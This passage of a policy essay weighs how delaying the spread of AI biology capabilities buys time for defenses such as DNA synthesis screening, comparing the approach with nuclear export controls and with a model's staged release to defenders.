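A defense that arrives after the buffer ends can still shorten the period of danger. Suppose a government takes S years to start work and L years to finish it, and the buffer lasts B years, with S and B both counted from when experts foresee the capability. If the defense comes late, people remain unprotected for this many years:

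**S + L − B**

If the government loses a year before starting, needs four years to finish and has a buffer of 18 months, people are unprotected for three and a half years. Moulange told Wiblin that he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent, and he expects the annual risk to rise. At a constant 2 percent a year, the risk over three and a half years is 6.8 percent. Either extending the buffer by a year or starting work a year earlier reduces it to 4.9 percent.

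The calculation assumes that the danger begins only when the buffer ends and disappears once the defense is ready, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Delaying the spread of a capability by a year requires every capable AI developer to cooperate, and the restrictions may slow useful research, whereas a government can start building defenses a year earlier on its own. The White House's 15-month delay in issuing its screening policy was more than twice as long as the four-to-seven-month lag between open and closed models.

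### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Suppliers and diplomats dealt with a few governments, each of which could order its program to stop. AI could help many individuals and small groups build biological weapons, and nobody can renounce those weapons on behalf of all of them. State programs also remain a danger. Moulange cites the State Department's assessment that Iran, North Korea and Russia are pursuing biological weapons, though a government could still abandon such a program after a change of leadership or a negotiated deal.

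Synthetic DNA is the closest biological equivalent to fissile material, but it is cheap. The researchers who built poliovirus in 2002 spent $300,000, and IFP estimates that the equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000. That price has halved roughly every three years or faster. Benchtop machines could let a laboratory make DNA it cannot buy, much as Pakistan learned to copy the inverters that Britain stopped selling it.

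Partial controls may work better against individuals than they did against governments. When one supplier refused Pakistan, it could try another, but a person who orders a dangerous sequence risks arrest. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of screening, because a city benefits from preventing even some thefts, while a single successful biological attack could cause a pandemic.

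For both biological and nuclear weapons, outside help probably matters most to people of moderate ability. Moulange thinks AI gives the largest boost to people with some training, because novices fail even with help and the best experts need less help. Denying nuclear exports should likewise have delayed a program most when it could use foreign equipment but could not make its own.

The nuclear record is most relevant as a warning about wasted time. The suppliers' group went more than thirteen years without a full meeting, although its members knew their controls on dual-use goods were incomplete. Biosecurity also has too few people responsible for known problems. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security, and in November Joshua and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on benchtop machines. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists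 roundtable also blamed slow progress on fragmented responsibility and a lack of champions.

The release of Claude Mythos shows how defenders can use a head start. Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and government agencies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's decision. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials worried about its safeguards and reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the government lifted its restrictions. SecureBio wants independent testing and common rules for access in place before a model reaches a comparable level in biology. Defenders would also need a longer head start in biology, because manufacturing a vaccine takes much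 longer than installing a software fix.

### Objections to relying on the time gained

Defenders might never catch up. oliviahelens and other IFP staff argue that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defenses, and that attackers gain more from AI. Attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and physical equipment. But respirators and air cleaning work against many airborne diseases, including ones AI helped design, without a new response to each pathogen, so governments have good reason to fund them early. They would do little against diseases that spread in other ways. If these defenses proved inadequate, Hendrycks's case for stricter controls would be stronger, even though falling costs would make the controls harder to maintain.

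Others hope that AI will speed up defense more than attack, in which case restricting it could do more harm than good. One startup, Radical Numerics, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to a Wired story listed by Homeland Security Newswire. AI may improve detection early on because it can help analysts search large sequencing datasets. Vaccines are harder to speed up. Suppose researchers need 3 months to design one, 6 months to test it and make the first doses, and 24 months to supply everyone. Even if AI made the design instant, the total would fall only from 33 months to 30. AI could save more time by improving trials or manufacturing, but regulators would still have to approve the vaccine and people would have to accept it. The possibility that AI favors defense is a good reason to give defenders early access, but not to give everyone the same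 access at once.

A delay could also make governments complacent. The United States resumed aid to Pakistan within months of the French plant's cancellation, when Pakistan's enrichment program was already under way. Voluntary DNA screening may also have made legislation seem less urgent. But governments do not necessarily prepare well without a delay either, as the hurried response to Fable showed.

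A fixed date for reviewing the delay could help. Moulange proposes giving a technical group 12 months to develop the best possible safeguards for open-weight models, then moving resources elsewhere if the group fails. Governments can miss deadlines, as the White House did, so someone also needs the authority and money to meet them. The new screening policy gives NIST much of that responsibility, but only "subject to the availability of funding".
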